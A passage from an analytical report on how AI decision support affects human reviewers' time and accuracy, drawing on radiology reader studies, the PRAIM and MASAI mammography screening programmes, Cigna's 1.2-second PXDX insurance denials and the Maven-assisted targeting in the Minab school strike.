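| Munich, all nine | 179 → 136 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
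| Munich, three inexperienced | 228 → 164 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Lausanne, junior | 107 → 122 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Lausanne, senior | 89 → 103 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

In Munich, the group as a whole was faster with AI and found more aneurysms without raising more false alarms. But the inexperienced readers' specificity fell by 15 points. With so few readings, chance could explain that drop, but there is stronger evidence that the AI's false marks influenced them. Where the AI had wrongly marked an artery, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The very experienced readers were equally certain with and without the false marks.

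For the Munich study, Kim and colleagues chose ten scans with at least one false mark and ten with only correct marks, so every scan without an aneurysm carried a false mark. The specificity figures therefore mostly describe how readers handled false marks. The study was much less able to show whether readers who rely on the AI hurry past aneurysms that it misses. Many readers were not worried about this because they assumed the company had designed its software to miss very little.

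In Lausanne, the AI slowed both readers, and none of the changes in sensitivity or specificity was statistically significant. Di Noto and colleagues suggest that the readers needed time to look at the extra image showing the AI's marks and to dismiss the false ones, which averaged 1.62 per scan. The AI also found only 74% of the aneurysms, fewer than either reader found alone, which limited how much it could help them.

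False marks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Munich AI also made them on half the scans. The Munich researchers told readers to look at the AI's marks first, which may have shortened their search, while the Lausanne readers could look at the two images in any order. The Munich readers were also much slower without AI, so they had more time to save. Because the two studies used different software, scans and readers, they cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

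In the Munich group, more experienced radiologists were faster and more accurate, and readers who took longer gave more unsure answers. Skill probably explains this pattern, so inexperienced readers would not necessarily improve by reading faster.

### Which readings become shorter

AI can save specialists more time on some cases than on others. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they saved an average of 18.0 seconds per woman without cancer and 11.1 seconds per woman with cancer.

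| Radiologists | Saved, no cancer | Saved, cancer | Sensitivity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 23.4 s | 15.4 s | 56.9% → 61.6% |
| Senior residents | 11.1 s | 5.5 s | 55.4% → 64.1% |
| Consultants | 15.8 s | 4.9 s | 68.5% → 70.5% |

Specificity stayed the same or rose slightly in all three groups. Without an imposed schedule, the radiologists seem to have used the AI's low scores to move quickly through normal mammograms, as Gommers had also suggested, and kept more of their time for suspicious ones. However, a low score would also encourage them to hurry through a mammogram showing a cancer that the AI had missed.

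Overruling the AI can also take time. Goh and colleagues cite the mammography pilot study in which the AI was right in 73% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the radiologists were right, readings took an average of 89 seconds, compared with 79 seconds overall. The radiologists may have noticed the error early and spent the extra ten seconds confirming it.

The time saved can also depend on what radiologists have to report. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, asked six radiologists to read CT scans from 277 patients with bowel cancer that might have spread to the liver. In some sessions they reported every abnormal spot in the liver, most of which were harmless cysts, and in others only the spots they suspected were cancer. In the table, sensitivity and specificity refer to identifying cancer.

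| Task | Median time | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every spot, without AI | 38 s | 68.0% | 82.8% |
| Every spot, with AI | 30 s | 67.8% | 83.9% |
| Suspicious spots, without AI | 18 s | 62.5% | 89.8% |
| Suspicious spots, with AI | 17 s | 66.8% | 89.6% |

When radiologists had to report every spot, AI saved them eight seconds but did not help them identify more cancers. The software measured each spot it found, so much of the saving may have come from faster documentation rather than faster diagnosis. When radiologists reported only suspicious spots, AI saved little time but raised sensitivity by about four percentage points. On this shorter task, AI slowed the three senior radiologists from 10 seconds to 12, perhaps because they were already so fast that looking at a second set of images took more time than it saved.

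In the same study, radiologists reading without AI took more than twice as long when they had to report every spot. Their sensitivity rose by 5.5 points, but their specificity fell by 7 points and their overall accuracy by 3. With AI, radiologists on the shorter task came close to the sensitivity reached on the longer task without AI, in less than half the time and without the extra false alarms. The maker of the AI funded the study.

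### Breast ultrasound in three seconds

The largest relative saving in reading time was in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Six radiologists read stored images from 258 examinations, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but that difference could be due to chance.

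Most of the time saved came from one radiologist, whose median reading time fell from 9 seconds to 3 with AI. The other five radiologists' medians changed by less than a second. Without AI, five of the six had medians below 6 seconds, and three of those five finished at least three-quarters of their readings in under 6 seconds, so the overall median of 6 seconds is hard to reconcile with the individual results.

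The radiologist who sped up most did not become more accurate. With AI, this radiologist caught more cancers (96.9%, up from 90.7%) but correctly cleared fewer harmless lumps (63.6%, down from 75.2%). Two radiologists with one year of experience had the largest accuracy gains, about ten points, but saved only about half a second per case. The gains in speed and accuracy therefore came mostly from different people, which the group averages do not show.

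Kwon and colleagues also counted how many of the six radiologists were right on each of the 33 cases that the AI got wrong. Their counts imply that accuracy on these cases fell from about 45% without AI to 36% with it. Given the radiologists' overall accuracy, their accuracy on the 225 cases that the AI got right must have risen from about 84% to 91%. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right on 87% of cases.

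The radiologists might have caught more of the AI's errors if they had taken longer, but the study cannot show this. Wrong advice can mislead people at any speed, and it did so in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment even when people had 25 seconds per case. Three seconds is a small part of a real ultrasound examination, which usually takes 10 to 15 minutes because a doctor has to scan the patient and write a report. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

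### Practice, stakes and the choice of cases

Practice may explain part of the time savings. In the Singapore and ultrasound studies, everyone read the cases without AI first and with AI later, so they had more practice by the time they used AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, one group of radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Without AI, they took about 45 seconds less per patient in the second session than in the first, which is nearly twice the largest average saving in Singapore. The study's reporting form was long and unfamiliar, so practice may matter less elsewhere.

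Practice is a weaker explanation for the difference between cases in Singapore, because it would have to save readers more time on women without cancer than on women with it. It also cannot easily explain the aneurysm results, because readers in both aneurysm studies had AI for some scans in the first session and for the rest in the second.

None of the readings affected a patient, though this may not have changed accuracy much. When Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, they found no detectable difference in accuracy or reading time. The radiologists in that study were also about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. But real consequences could change how people respond to AI. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's marks for legal reasons, even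 when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

The mix of cases can distort the results more. Half of the women in the mammography and ultrasound studies had cancer, and 37% of the Lausanne patients had an aneurysm, whereas about 2% of people in general have one. Suppose an AI finds 90% of aneurysms and wrongly marks 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 20 of whom have an aneurysm, it would mark 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. Radiologists checking its marks would spend most of their time dismissing false ones. But they would also see far more normal scans, on which the Singapore radiologists saved the most time. Records from screening programmes, where cancer is rare, are a better guide to the total time saved.

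Few of these studies separate difficult cases from easy ones, and those that do rarely report both time and accuracy for them. The Singapore researchers divided reading times by whether a woman had cancer, but this does not reliably show how difficult a case was, since a large tumour can be easy to see and a normal mammogram of dense tissue can be hard to clear. Kwon and colleagues gave separate scores for tumours of up to 2 centimetres, which are harder to recognise. AI raised the radiologists' score on these tumours from 0.889 to 0.933, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, but the reading times cover all cases together.

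A reader study could test the effect of time directly by randomly assigning different time limits, with and without AI, much as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. It would also need enough difficult cases with wrong AI advice to measure accuracy on them separately. Kwon and colleagues had only 33 AI errors among 258 cases, and an AI that was right 98% of the time would have made about five. Researchers could add errors deliberately, as Rastogi and colleagues did, but those errors might be too easy to spot.

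## Records from systems in everyday use

In Germany's breast screening programme, only about six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so radiologists mostly read normal mammograms. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined what happened when radiologists could use AI to sort the mammograms. It included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist and decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

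The software came from the Berlin company Vara, which employs some of the researchers. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone read them (advice first). For the most suspicious ones, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious (answer first). The alert marked the worrying region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The table covers women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI.

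| AI's classification | Share of examinations | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | 16 s |
| Neither | 39.1% | 30 s |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | 99 s |

These times resemble the rule that Rastogi and colleagues tested, with the least time spent on cases the AI confidently cleared, but here the radiologists decided how long to spend. The researchers could not measure how long the radiologists took when they read without the AI. Radiologists probably read clearly normal mammograms quickly anyway, so PRAIM cannot show whether they shifted time from easy cases to difficult ones, saved time on the easy ones, or read at their usual pace.

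### Thirteen minutes or eighty hours per cancer

Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Of the women whose assessments changed, 204 had cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The median highly suspicious examination took 69 seconds longer than the median examination with no tag or alert. If each alert added that much time, the alerts added about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. This rough estimate leaves out the later discussions and tests. The alerts also showed radiologists where to look, so radiologists might have found far fewer cancers by spending the same extra time without them.

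Slowing down on the examinations tagged as normal would be much less efficient. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 such examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI software to read the images, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have led some radiologists to overlook cancers. But both groups sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion, and with so few cancers, the difference in detection rates could be due to chance or to differences between the groups.

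If the tag did cause the whole gap, and one radiologist per examination could close it by spending 30 more seconds, finding the 16 additional cancers would take about 1,290 extra hours in total, or about 80 hours per cancer.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 against 6.0).

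Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would read 56.7% fewer examinations, and the estimated detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group. Reading time would fall by less, about 43%, because radiologists already spent less time on these examinations, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others.

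### Fewer readers in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, which makes its comparison more reliable than PRAIM's. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. With AI, one radiologist read the examinations that the software rated low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI also provided decision support during the reading.

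Using AI in cancer screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 2.2% were recalled with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

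If the 44% refers to the number of readings, about 12 in every 100 examinations still had two readers. Compared with standard screening, the AI-supported procedure used fewer readings for lower-risk examinations and no more for high-risk ones. The radiologists may still have spent longer on individual high-risk examinations, which a count of readings would not show.

The trial also followed women for cancers that appeared after screening. These interval cancers reveal some of the mistakes that radiologists and the AI both made. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), was designed to check that AI did not make interval cancers more common. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women and 93 women. AI was therefore no worse by the trial's standard, but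 chance could explain the reduction.

Figures from the European panel and epocrates, a medical reference service, imply that screening caught about 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening and prevented at most about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 were at the earliest stage, before spreading into surrounding tissue, and some cancers at this stage never spread.

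MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use less of its radiologists' time without losing accuracy. It does not show that radiologists can safely spend less time on each reading, because the trial changed the number of readers and introduced AI support at the same time. A Hungarian programme, described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), instead used AI to increase the time people spent on some cases. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI flagged some for a further review, which found additional cancers.

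### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Unlike the radiologists in the screening programmes, who looked at every image, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on denials without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, they used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

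PXDX used simple matching rather than AI that learns from data. Cigna staff had listed the tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular illnesses, and the software flagged claims that did not match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica the system was used to reject claims quickly.

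If the doctors approved every denial that the software suggested, their accuracy on those cases was the same as the software's. Making them wait 30 seconds before signing each batch could improve it only if they read the files during that time.

Even that might not be enough, as one patient's case illustrates. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor's mistake seems to have come from the standard the doctor applied, which more time might not have changed.

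Cigna's doctors also had reasons to work fast. They received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. For treatments that needed advance approval, the company's dashboards listed about four minutes per case, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a group of US physicians. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues objecting that this was too little time to do the job well. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

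The reporting prompted a committee of the US House of Representatives to ask Cigna for documents in May 2023, and several state and federal regulators were also examining whether the denials were legal (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which Cigna members accused the company of violating California's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. A court can decide whether a 1.2-second review meets that standard without establishing how many of the denials were wrong.

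### A thousand targets in a day

Military commanders value speed because a target may move or attack first. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a demonstration in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike.

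*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone had to decide, because many people can review different targets at the same time, and planners may have chosen some of them long before the war.

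Some of the time saved came from moving information faster. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a US general who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster delivery can give pilots more time to think before they act. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the people reviewing targets had very little time and that mistakes would follow.

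One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

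Press accounts disagree about how much AI contributed:

- Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target, and that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause.
- EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.
- Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

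These accounts can all be partly right, since software that recommends targets from an outdated list will repeat the list's mistakes.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find newer information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Studying it longer would only have made them more certain. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the analyst's note was missed and that the military's systems did not share information.

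According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's image recognition identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The building at Minab, however, may not have been difficult for the AI to recognise. The mistake there was about what the building was used for, which an image recognition system could get wrong even in perfect weather.

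After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic check for outdated records could add the missing information without slowing every decision. But if the check relied on the same outdated records, it would only make the target look more certain.

### Judging a short review

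A short review can be appropriate for an easy case. Sixteen seconds may be enough for a mammogram that the AI has correctly cleared, and a doctor may need only a moment to reject a claim submitted twice by mistake. Average times also hide large differences between cases. Half of the PRAIM examinations tagged as normal took 16 seconds or less, but the average was 39 seconds, so a minority must have taken far longer. The records do not show whether those cases were difficult or the readers were interrupted.

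Everyday records often lack the correct answers needed to tell whether short reviews cause mistakes. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts in PRAIM, and only later diagnoses can show how many of those women had cancer. Insurance appeals are even less informative. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and patients appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so the share of successful appeals would not give the error rate for all denials.

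Records of military strikes have the same gap. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot know whether AI is making things better or worse unless they assess the effects of their operations.

Even a full count of mistakes made with AI would need to be compared with the rate of mistakes made without it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians in 2021. The US military has clearly made such mistakes before, but three cases cannot show whether AI has made them more or less common per strike.

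*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. It found more civilian harm afterwards and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effects from those of other changes in the campaign. In Iraq and Syria, even the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

An insurer could estimate how many of its denials are wrong by having independent doctors review the full files of 400 chosen at random. If they found 5% of them wrong, the true rate would probably be within about two percentage points of that. At half an hour per file, the audit would take 200 hours. To measure the effect of review time, the insurer would also have to assign some claims at random to a longer review by its own doctors, and have the independent doctors judge the decisions in both groups.

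A military could not responsibly run such an experiment on live strikes, but it could use old target files, some of them containing outdated records. One group of reviewers would have a short time with each file, and the other would have a long time. Half of each group could also see current satellite images. If Semafor's account of Minab is right, the extra time should mainly help the reviewers who can see those images.
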